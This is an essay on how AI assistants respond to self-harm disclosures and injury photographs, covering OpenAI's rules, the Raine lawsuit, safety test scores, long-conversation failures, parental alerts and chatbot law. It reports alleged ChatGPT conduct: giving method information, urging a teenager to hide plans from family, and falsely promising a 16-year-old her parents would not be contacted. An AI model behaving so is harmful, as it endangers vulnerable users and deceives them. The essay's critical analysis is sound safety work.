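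The family's lawyers describe this as a ban on any discussion of suicide or self-harm, but the wording they quote covers only requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", which is how a platform would describe posts it wants to remove. A person who writes that they have hurt themselves isn't requesting such content. The rule's drafters may have been thinking of stories and instructions, not disclosures, but a model trained on it could still have learned to avoid the whole subject.

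OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec on 8 May 2024 (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). Its approach to distress was nearly the opposite of the earlier one. According to the complaint, the assistant now had to give users space to feel "heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources where they applied, and not "change or quit the conversation". OpenAI also told it not to encourage or enable self-harm.

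The lawyers say OpenAI weakened its safeguards again in February 2025, when it left self-harm off a list of disallowed content and covered it under a heading about taking care in risky situations. This argument is less persuasive than their criticism of the 2024 change, because the February version still barred the assistant from encouraging or enabling self-harm, and the instruction to stay in the conversation was already nine months old. They also note that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April. The new wording may have contributed, but he was also becoming more distressed, and the instruction to stay was in place before he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork.

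OpenAI asked the assistant to keep talking about self-harm without reinforcing it. Helpline volunteers do both, so the instructions are compatible, despite the argument that they conflict. But they are much harder to follow for a model that has also learned to agree with people.

The version OpenAI (2025) published in October keeps both instructions but gives them different levels of authority. Developers and users cannot switch off the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm, but they can explicitly override the advice about empathy and support, which is a default. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document, so it is better evidence of how the company wants them to respond than of how they actually respond.

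The October rules also cover people who never state an intention. If the context strongly suggests that someone's life is at risk, the assistant should respond as though they had stated one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user mentions losing their job and being unable to pay the rent, then asks where to buy an ordinary object. OpenAI counts a reply that offers sympathy and then lists shops as a violation. A photograph can also supply this kind of context, so the assistant may need to respond to a visible injury even when the user asks about something else.

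OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out stricter principles for users aged 13 to 17, which put safety first even when it conflicts with other goals. Under these principles, the model should also point teenagers towards people they trust offline, and towards emergency services if the danger is imminent. OpenAI planned to apply the teenage version whenever its software was unsure of someone's age, so some adults would get it too. Mistaking an adult for a teenager does little harm here, because most of the same response is right for a distressed person of either age.

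OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a newer feature that reminds teenagers to be cautious about sharing private or sensitive images. The advice is sensible for a revealing selfie or a page with a home address on it, but it could also stop a 14-year-old who has finally decided to show somebody an injury, and who may take it to mean that the subject is unwelcome. Adding that they can describe what happened in words would protect their privacy while still letting them talk about it.

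### The parts of a reply

When an injury looks recent, an assistant should address treatment before feelings. The NICE guideline on self-harm recommends that professionals establish early on how serious an injury is and how urgently it needs care. An assistant can do a limited version of this by asking whether the bleeding has stopped, whether the person feels faint or numb, and whether they have taken anything. A photograph won't show poisoning, and someone who may have poisoned themselves needs emergency help even if they feel well.

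OpenAI wants its models to give medical information and advise when to see a doctor, but to leave diagnosis to professionals. This suits photos of wounds, since an assistant can't do much more from a picture. Lighting and angle can make an injury look better than it is, and false reassurance is the most dangerous mistake an assistant can make here. OpenAI also tells the assistant not to recommend specific treatments in conversations about mental health. A model that applied this rule too broadly might withhold ordinary first aid advice, which would be absurd and would go against OpenAI's promise of easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information".

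Next, the assistant should acknowledge the person, ideally in a sentence that would fit only them. OpenAI's model answer to a user who asks about suicide methods shows how hard this is. It rightly declines, then follows with nearly 150 words of comfort and referral, including an assurance that there are people who care deeply about the user. The assistant can't know that, and a user who has just explained that they have nobody will notice. OpenAI warns against unrealistic reassurance in the same rules.

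The assistant can simply acknowledge that the person has shown it something difficult and say it is glad they did. It shouldn't praise the photograph, and it should comment on how bad the injury looks only as far as treatment requires, because people who self-harm often compare injuries and may hear "minor" as a judgement.

The assistant then needs to ask plainly whether the person wanted to die, whether they still do, and whether they are likely to hurt themselves again tonight. Clinicians are trained to ask about this directly, and researchers have not found that asking gives people the idea. None of the sample replies about suicide in OpenAI's rules includes these questions. They express concern, list helplines and offer to listen, but leave the user to volunteer the most important fact.

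NICE tells professionals not to use risk scales to predict who will self-harm again or die by suicide, because such scales predict badly. The assistant should therefore stay attentive even if the person answers "no". OpenAI also objects, elsewhere in its rules, to questions asked to decide whether to refuse. A person who suspects that an honest answer will end the conversation has a reason to lie, so the assistant should make clear that it is asking to help.

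The assistant should not provide methods of self-harm or help someone hide self-harm that is still going on. Refusing to help with concealment is hard because people also have good reasons for privacy. A woman with ten-year-old scars who asks what to wear to a wedding is asking for advice about clothes. But if a boy asks how to keep last night's injury from his mother, helping him hide it would leave him alone with it. The assistant can decline that part and talk with him about what he fears would happen if she knew.

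According to the complaint, ChatGPT discouraged Adam Raine from letting his family discover what he was planning and presented itself as the one that truly understood him. If so, it encouraged him to hide his plan from the people best placed to stop him.

The reply should encourage the person to contact someone else. A question about who is in the house, or who they would least mind telling, is harder to ignore than a general suggestion to reach out. If they name a sister, the assistant can offer to help them write her a message. The reply should also include helplines, especially for someone who can't name anyone.

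All this won't fit in one message. For a fresh injury, the first reply might need only a sentence of acknowledgement, the urgent medical questions and the question about suicide. Someone who is frightened or in pain will not read five paragraphs, and may not read past the second line.

### Four pictures

If a young man sends a photograph of a fresh injury with no words, Meta would remove it from a public feed, but the assistant's first concern should be whether he needs treatment. If he answers that the injury is small and clean and that he doesn't want to die, the conversation can become less urgent. He then needs simple first aid advice, some interest in what happened, and perhaps one suggestion about whom to tell, without a helpline number at the end of every message.

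If the person's answers are worrying, the assistant should deal with that before anything else. The Edelson PC complaint alleges that Adam sent ChatGPT photographs of injuries from suicide attempts, and that ChatGPT recognised a medical emergency but carried on with the conversation. If so, better image recognition would not have helped. An assistant that recognises an emergency should urge the person to call for help and ask who is nearby, and it should keep returning to both until it gets an answer, even if the person wants to discuss something else.

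The second picture is a holiday photo of a woman with healed scars on her arm. She sends it to ask which island is in the background. Meta would take no action on the picture under its rule on scars, and the assistant should just name the island. OpenAI's test is whether the context strongly suggests a credible risk, and old scars in a beach photo don't meet that test. A sympathetic paragraph about self-harm would show her that the assistant had focused on her scars instead of her question.

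If one of the marks looked fresh, the assistant could name the island and then ask in a single sentence whether she is all right. She can easily ignore the question. A wrong guess would still be embarrassing, so the assistant should ask about the injury without assuming how she got it.

In another conversation, a father sends a photograph he found on his daughter's phone. If he posted it to ask other parents for advice, Meta would remove it as graphic. An assistant's most likely mistake is to treat him as the injured person and say it is sorry he feels this way. He needs to know whether the injury in the picture may need treatment and whether to worry about her safety tonight. After that, he mostly needs help talking to her. He could tell her calmly that he has seen the picture, and listen before proposing anything. Shouting or demanding to see her arms is likely to make her better at hiding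 her injuries. He should also contact her doctor, and put medicines and anything else dangerous out of reach in the meantime.

The assistant can't be sure that the user is her father. The photograph could be the user's own, and a teenager might well claim to be a parent to ask, so it is worth checking that each answer would be safe for the daughter to read. Nearly everything above passes, but a list of places where young people hide things would fail because it would be just as useful to someone who wanted to hide them.

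In the last case, a company that moderates posts sends an assistant thousands of images and wants a category for each. The platform's rules still determine whether a post comes down, and the assistant helps apply them. Under the two levels in OpenAI's rules, the company can override the default about empathy and get only a label, but it can't get a model that encourages self-harm. A refusal would be counterproductive, because a human moderator would have to look at the picture instead.

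An assistant in an ordinary chat app can't check whether a user is a nurse, but this rarely matters. Advice on dressing a wound or help with wording a clinical note does no harm if the user isn't one. Explaining what makes an injury more dangerous could do harm, and a real nurse can find that information in clinical sources that a stranger in distress is less likely to open. If a nurse or moderator mentions that they can't stop thinking about the pictures, the assistant should pause any labelling and respond to that.

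### What the tests measure

OpenAI publishes more figures on self-harm than it used to. Its August safety report, *GPT-5.6* (2026), compares the new default model in ChatGPT with earlier ones by the share of replies that did not break the company's rules.

| Self-harm test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 84.6% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
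| Image with text | 87.1% | 93.8% | 92.3% |
| Users under 18 | Not reported | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Simulated long conversations | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

OpenAI built these tests from cases that its models were getting wrong, so the results are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. It also tested the models at their lowest reasoning settings and without the additional filters that protect users. The rows use different cases, so the high score for under-18s doesn't show that teenagers get safer replies than adults.

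Scores from different years are no easier to compare. An October 2025 report from OpenAI shows GPT-5 improving from 87.4% in its August version to 93.3% in its October version on conversations in which users expressed an intention to self-harm. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that, in another OpenAI test, GPT-5 responded as specified in 91% of 1,000 critical conversations, up from 77% for its previous version. GPT-5.3 Instant later scored only 84.6% on the text test in the table. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model was worse, because OpenAI keeps replacing questions that have become easy.

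OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all the safety tests, and generally better on those that include pictures. Astra also did much better on tests using conversations in which no single message reveals what the user may be planning. Of all the tests, these are the closest to the case of the young man who sends a photograph and no words. OpenAI ran some of these tests with a safeguard it calls "safety context", which lets the model consider warning signs from several conversations together.

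None of these tests fully covers his case. OpenAI's image tests pair pictures with requests that its rules forbid, and check whether the model gives a forbidden answer. He sent a picture of an injury and requested nothing, so a model could score 100% on these tests and still give him a useless two-sentence reply. OpenAI measures needless refusals separately. It found Astra less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add "unnecessarily judgmental caveats", but it doesn't give a separate result for self-harm.

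The company also writes the rules, chooses the cases and marks the answers. Noe and colleagues provide a small outside check. Adding a picture affected models in different ways. GPT-5 and Gemini gave slightly more unsafe answers than they did to the same request in words, although only Gemini's increase was statistically significant. The open models became less useful but no less safe. Human raters also found pictures harder. Their agreement was 0.68 for replies to prompts with pictures and 0.81 for replies to prompts in words, where 1 is perfect agreement.

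### When the conversation is long

On 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged in a post that the Edelson PC complaint quotes that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions". It said parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its rules forbid.

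Some of the reasons are mechanical. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to process, ChatGPT drops part of it, giving priority to keeping the newest and most relevant messages. OpenAI admits that the user may not know this has happened. A disclosure from the first evening could be dropped while the person who made it assumes that the assistant still remembers it. The assistant also rereads its own replies, so an answer that went slightly too far can become the starting point for the next. OpenAI instructs its models not to let their earlier messages change how they interpret the rules, which suggests that it takes this risk seriously.

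According to the complaint, OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single prompts, which would have missed the problem. The company now also runs simulated conversations, in which another AI system plays a determined user and responds to the model's replies. In the table, the share of messages that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 9.9% for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

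The 90.1% score applies to each message. If every message had an independent 9.9% chance of failing, only about one in eight conversations with 20 replies would have no failures. At June's rate, about one in two would. Real conversations should go far better, because failures probably cluster in a few bad conversations and the simulated users were trying to cause them. But the chance of at least one failure still grows with each message, so a small rate per message is not reassuring for someone who sends hundreds in a day.

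OpenAI called the drop statistically significant but released the model anyway. In a trial with real users, it saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm, and it promised to investigate why the two results differed. The trial is better evidence about typical conversations but weaker evidence about the longest and darkest ones, which are so rare that a trial may include only a few.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* mentions remedies the company has tried, including transferring sensitive conversations to safer models and reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. The transfer makes sense if the new model gets the conversation history, so that the person doesn't have to explain everything again. A break reminder suits someone who has lost track of time while working, but someone who has just disclosed self-harm late at night could take it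 as a hint to leave.

### Should an assistant end the conversation?

Adam Raine's parents want OpenAI to go back to refusing. Their lawyers argue that the safest response is sometimes to end the exchange and direct the person to real help, and that the instruction never to quit kept Adam talking to software when he needed a human. A great advantage of ending the conversation is that it prevents harmful answers later in a long chat without relying on the model's judgement.

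The lawyers also cite a September 2025 open letter in which a group of clinicians recommends that, as soon as someone expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT should state that it is not human and can't provide the support they need, and direct them to people they trust or a crisis line. OpenAI's rules give a very similar reply as an example of a violation. In that example, the assistant explains that it isn't a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives a helpline number. The clinicians' message is honest and discourages people from relying on software. OpenAI presumably objects that it sounds like a brush-off. An assistant can address both concerns by explaining what it is and suggesting a helpline without implying that it would like the person to go away.

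Other developers have also been reluctant to end conversations with people who may be at risk of self-harm. When Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations in August 2025, it told the models not to use that ability if someone might be at risk of harming themselves or others. Meta's practice of keeping a livestream running after a suicide threat is a weaker precedent, because livestream viewers can call an ambulance and there may be no one else in a private chat to do so.

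The family's strongest evidence is what ChatGPT allegedly told Adam. If it gave him information about methods and discouraged him from involving his family, those replies broke OpenAI's rule against enabling self-harm. The case would then show how dangerous it is for an assistant to stay in a conversation and break its rules, but it would be weaker evidence about an assistant that stays and follows them. OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT repeatedly told him to seek help doesn't settle the matter in its favour, because a suggestion that someone has ignored 99 times is no longer much of a safeguard.

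Neither side can cite a study that compares people whose conversations ended with people whose conversations continued. The argument for ending the conversation also depends on the person then turning to someone else. Many will, but someone who chose an assistant because they were ashamed or had nobody to call may just close the laptop or open a new chat.

If safeguards work best in short exchanges, a fresh conversation is safer than message 300 of an old one, as long as the model is told about the danger. As a compromise, developers could restart the model's context without ending the conversation the person sees. The model would get a short summary of the risk and the latest few messages, but not the weeks of drifting conversation before them. A separate system could also check each reply before it appears, and its judgment would not be weakened by a long history with the user.

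Once a person has said they may hurt themselves, the assistant can refuse to discuss methods for the rest of the conversation, however they phrase the question and however long they persist, and still talk with them about their mother, their exams or how to get through the next hour. If it can't keep refusing while talking about other things, it shouldn't be having the conversation. Even then, the best time to end it is after someone else has joined the person at risk.

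## Help messages, alerts to other people and human review

An assistant can show a help message that encourages someone to call a helpline or tell a relative, and the company that runs it can alert another person directly. Social media platforms have done both for years. Help messages are common and mostly harmless, though many people ignore them. Alerts could do more good, but they can do serious damage if they go to the wrong person.

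### What follows a search or a report

When someone searches for a self-harm term, a platform can show a help message before the results or instead of them. When a user reports a post out of worry for its writer, the platform can tell the writer that somebody is concerned and list places to get help. Software can do both. If a post suggests immediate danger, a human reviewer may look at it, and Meta's reviewers can contact the emergency services. But if the police visit unnecessarily, the person may never mention self-harm online again.

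In February 2026, Meta said Instagram would alert parents who supervise a teenager's account if the teenager repeatedly searched for terms about suicide or self-harm within a short time.

### Whether people use the help on offer

In their British survey, Marchant and colleagues asked about the lists of services and tips that platforms show, and about other ways of getting help.

| | Share of respondents |
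|---|---|
| Had seen a message listing sources of help | 77.9% |
| Had contacted one of the professional services | 34.0% |
| Would be likely to try one of the tips | 19.4% |
| Would be more likely to seek or accept help by text or messaging than by helpline | 79.8% |
| Would be more likely to seek or accept help specific to their area | 56.7% |
| Would like the option of having someone contact them | 46.0% |

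The 34% who had contacted a service did not necessarily do so because of a message. Nearly all the respondents had self-harmed, so many would have had other reasons to know about these services. The published results also don't show whether the contact helped. Still, a third is a large share for a notice that takes almost no effort to display.

The messages do less to stop people from looking at self-harm content. The paper reports that 20.8% said a message would stop them searching, although the counts printed beside that figure give 26.2%. It reports that 52.8% felt the listed services were not relevant to them, but the counts give 47.2%. Either way, most people would keep searching, and about half felt the services were not relevant to them.

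The interviews suggest why. One British participant kept seeing American phone numbers. Another thought that suggesting a break from the screen might help someone with moderate depression, but that advice to do something enjoyable would be of little use to someone planning suicide. Several disliked talking on the phone and wanted a live chat they could open immediately.

Opinion was more divided on the message a platform sends after someone reports a post out of concern. Two thirds of respondents (66.3%) thought it was helpful and 28% said it would make them more likely to seek help, but 50.6% thought it could make someone feel isolated or lonely. At least one respondent in six must therefore have thought the message was both helpful and potentially isolating. Only a fifth had ever seen such a message, so most were imagining how it would feel.

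Someone who is reported anonymously may learn that they have worried a stranger, but the report doesn't give them anyone to talk to. Interviewees often preferred to write to the person directly, and many thought a message from a friend meant more than one from a platform. But one admitted that they didn't always know what to say. A platform could suggest a few opening lines to the worried friend before offering the report button.

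### Making a help message worth reading

The survey supports improving help messages by listing services that operate where the person lives, including one they can reach by text, and saying what will happen when they get in touch. "You can text this number tonight and a trained volunteer will reply" is easier to act on than a list of six organisations.

An assistant can give more specific suggestions than a search page. If a student has said that her flatmates would overhear a phone call, it can suggest a text service instead of a phone helpline. If she has also said that she tried that service and waited an hour for a reply, giving her the same number again won't help and will show her that the assistant didn't take her answer into account.

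Companies can also show help messages outside the model's reply, in a banner or card. Anthropic said in December 2025 that software checking conversations with its assistant, Claude, could trigger a banner with local crisis services. A banner appears even if the model's reply doesn't mention help, and it allows the reply to be more personal. But users will soon stop noticing a banner that appears after every message.

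The fullest recent test of an assistant's referrals is *ChatGPT for Teens*, by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for children. It covers the version of ChatGPT for under-18s that OpenAI launched in August 2026. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists first judged that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the launch.

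| Share of replies to the 201 prompts that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

For prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of responses naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, while the share giving any resource stayed at 88%. The steepest fall was for depression, from 63% to 3%. Some of this change may be reasonable, since a teenager who is low but in no danger may need her mother more than a crisis line, but that is a weak reason to leave out the hotline when the subject is suicide. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teenage settings are not necessarily the cause.

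The psychiatrists thought none of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder called for a crisis resource, but 27 of ChatGPT's replies included one. Common Sense Media worries that teenagers who keep seeing unnecessary referrals will stop reading them before they need one. The replies had also become about half as long, but on matched prompts their reading level had risen from roughly eighth grade to tenth, making them harder for a frightened 13-year-old to understand.

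An earlier Common Sense Media test (2025) of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI found that all four had improved at handling explicit suicide and self-harm content but often failed to recognise other mental health conditions. A help message that appears only in response to explicit words will also miss people with those conditions.

### How OpenAI alerts parents and chosen contacts

OpenAI began alerting parents in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's family sued the company. Under the process described in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent and a teenager first link their accounts. If software then detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. The company expected some false alarms but said alerting a parent was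 better than staying silent.

A parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts (Fortune, 2026), and the teenager can end the link at any time, according to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025). OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so. In July 2026 the company extended the alerts to linked accounts that it bans for violent activity, and in August it added eating disorders. The July update, described in OpenAI's *Einführung von Kindersicherungen*, excludes fiction, gaming and general anger. Because teenagers also write sad stories, self-harm alerts would benefit from an equally clear list of exclusions.

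Adults have had a similar option since May 2026. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature that lets a user nominate one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A reviewer then decides whether to send the alert, and OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. The alert says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but it includes no part of the chat.

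This design is better than the parental alert in two respects. The user chooses who will be alerted, and the warning gives the user a chance to speak to that person before the company does. It also spares the user the shock of finding out afterwards that the conversation was less private than it seemed.

ChatGPT's crisis feature only helps people who know about it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the health reporter Rhitu Chatterjee asked a colleague to open a new account. Nothing during sign-up mentioned the feature, and when the colleague asked the voice version about it, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature was not yet available by voice and that it had seen "good adoption", but gave no numbers.

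Suicide prevention specialists interviewed for the story saw some value in it. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a non-profit that organises peer support groups, said members had asked for a feature like this that they could set up while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. That belief makes them unlikely to nominate a friend during a crisis. OpenAI should therefore offer the feature at sign-up, as a doctor's surgery asks for an emergency contact.

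NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. That is about 6,000 people an hour, far more than a small team could review. Most of them presumably have nobody linked to their account, so no alert is possible. Software must still select which of the remaining conversations reviewers see. Reviewers can stop a mistaken alert, but they can't act on a conversation that the software never passes to them.

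### When the alert does not come

Common Sense Media also tested the parental alerts. Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent account. Posing as teenagers, they explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No alert arrived for any of these conversations.

Alerts did arrive on two accounts that testers had used for weeks. The older account received one three hours after the first disclosure serious enough to need an alert, and another three days after that disclosure. The other account, created after the August launch, also received two, each within an hour of testing on the subject it concerned. Neither of these later alerts gave parents the time of the conversation, and no more followed as the conversations continued.

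Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a disclosure is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework would be poorly protected the first time she mentioned self-harm.

OpenAI disputes the test. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, the company said linking can take hours to take effect and most of the tests had probably ended before then. It had told Common Sense Media that the delay was about three hours, but added this to its help pages only after seeing the draft. The testers checked their records and found that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and had still received no alert.

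The missing alerts on those accounts are hard to dismiss, but the evidence for the theory about account history is weaker, because the accounts differed in other ways. The new accounts were on the free tier, while at least one account that received an alert was paid, and the older accounts had been linked for much longer. A better test would link a group of accounts for a week, use half for homework and half for conversations about low mood, and then make the same disclosure on all of them.

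A three-hour delay is a problem because a parent may set up the link on the evening they become worried, and would reasonably assume that it works straight away.

Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to OpenAI figures reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but 2% of a million teenagers is 20,000, and their use would include the long conversations in which safeguards weaken. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published in August, the non-profit Common Sense Media asked for more useful numbers, including how many accounts are linked, how long alerts take and how many emergencies they miss.

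### Guessing a user's age

Since January 2026 OpenAI has used software to estimate which accounts belong to under-18s, so that teenagers who claim to be adults still get the stricter version. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the signals the software uses, such as the account's age, the times of day the user is active and the user's stated age.

Common Sense Media tried to get ChatGPT to move accounts registered to 19-year-olds to its teenage version. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about middle school, puberty and needing a lift from their parents, and some said that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age, but the accounts never moved to the teenage version. A week may be too short for software that relies on patterns over time, but it shouldn't need a pattern when a user has said that they are 13.

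The software also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version until they prove their age. They do this through Persona, an outside company that may ask for a selfie or an official document. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes these within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them. Even so, someone who has just written about hurting themselves may not want to send a selfie to a company they don't know.

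Even when the system correctly identifies a user as a teenager, it sends an alert only if the teenager has a linked parent. For all other users, protection depends on what the assistant says.

### The wrong alert, or the wrong person

Across millions of users, self-harm is rare enough that even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Human review is there to remove them, because parents who receive many will begin to ignore the alerts. The usual argument for sensitive alerts is that a false alarm is embarrassing and a missed emergency can be fatal, which is persuasive for a single family but weaker at this scale.

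A correct alert can also do harm. One of the teenagers that Common Sense Media invented for its test lived with an abusive father. Common Sense Media counted the missing alert as a failure, but alerting him might have put a real girl in that house in serious danger. Tech Edition (2025) noted that OpenAI's announcement did not explain what would happen when the parent was the danger. An alert could also harm a teenager who is distressed about being gay and whose parents would throw him out for it, because they will ask questions even if the alert quotes nothing he said.

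A reviewer who sees signs of abuse should be able to withhold the alert and contact someone else, such as a child protection service. Teenagers could also choose a second adult in advance, perhaps an aunt or a school nurse. OpenAI currently lets adults choose their contact but limits teenagers to the parent or guardian on the linked account, although teenagers have more need of the choice.

Emergency services are the last resort. In 2025 OpenAI said it was still working out when to involve them, for instance if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. The company may not know where the person is, and a police officer with no mental health training may make the situation worse. These are good reasons to try the person and their contacts first, but weaker reasons to do nothing when somebody may be dying.

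A teenager who learns that ChatGPT may alert her parents can unlink the account, open another one or stop mentioning self-harm. This drawback of alerts is the hardest to measure, and no published study shows how many teenagers respond in these ways. Falsely telling her that her parents won't be alerted would be worse, and something close to this has happened. Common Sense Media recorded ChatGPT saying, on a 16-year-old's linked account, that it would not contact her parents. Strictly speaking, OpenAI's reviewers would contact them, but no teenager would draw that distinction. A girl who relies on such a promise and whose parents are then alerted has been deceived, and she may not confide in the next person who offers to listen.

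An assistant should explain the limits of privacy when someone asks, and preferably before a disclosure. School counsellors do this at a first meeting, and many young people talk to them anyway.

### Who sees the photograph

A picture of an injury can identify someone through a tattoo, a school uniform or the room behind them, even if it doesn't show their face. The picture also stays in the chat history, where a sibling who borrows the phone might find it. OpenAI's practice has been to erase deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. But few people who send such a picture late at night will remember to delete the chat.

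OpenAI's alerts leave out the conversation, so a parent or chosen contact should not receive the image. But the image could still be used for training, which the sender may not expect. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT uses teenagers' data for training by default, as it does adults', though a parent with a linked account can turn this off. It would be more considerate for OpenAI to exclude any picture its software has flagged for self-harm, unless the sender gives specific permission.

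Deleting everything quickly also removes evidence that may be needed later. At Molly Russell's inquest, the coroner learned things from Pinterest's detailed records that were missing from Meta's narrower disclosure. A family can find out what an assistant told their child only if the conversation, and perhaps the picture, has been kept. A company could keep flagged material for a fixed period in a separate store that only reviewers and courts can open, and tell users that it does so.

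Human reviewers see the material that alerts leave out. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Reviewing an assistant's conversations may be harder in some ways than moderating posts, because a reviewer reads about someone's despair at length, makes a decision that could affect whether that person lives, and may never find out what happened. Some reviewers will have self-harmed, as had a volunteer moderator in Haime and colleagues' study who later copied something from a post they were moderating.

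Reviewers often won't need to see the picture clearly. If the messages already show that someone is in danger, the reviewer can send the alert without opening the image. If not, the software could first show a short description or a blurred greyscale version. Human review is one of the few parts of an assistant where the blurring used by platforms is useful.

### What the law requires of chatbots

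New York and California both legally require help messages in companion chatbots, which can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that they are not talking to a human.

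California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content. Operators must publish the protocol, which must include crisis referrals. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not require operators to alert a parent or anyone else.

From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A chatbot that gave hotline numbers to people asking about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder would have a higher count than one that gave them only to people in danger, and might be mistaken for the safer one.

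Rules elsewhere focus more on content and honesty than on referrals. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and bans systems that exploit a person's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. It has no specific rule on help messages. Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to keep self-harm material away from children. Britain's Online Safety Act, as passed, covered chatbots that search the web or let users share material with one another, but left out some private ones. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

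American states have also gone to court under older laws. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, alleging that its chatbots encouraged suicide and self-injury and that the company misled families about safety. The case relies largely on consumer protection law, so it does not depend on a chatbot statute. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. That removes the risk of a harmful reply for teenagers it correctly identifies, but it also means nobody on the service will notice if one of them tries to disclose self-harm.
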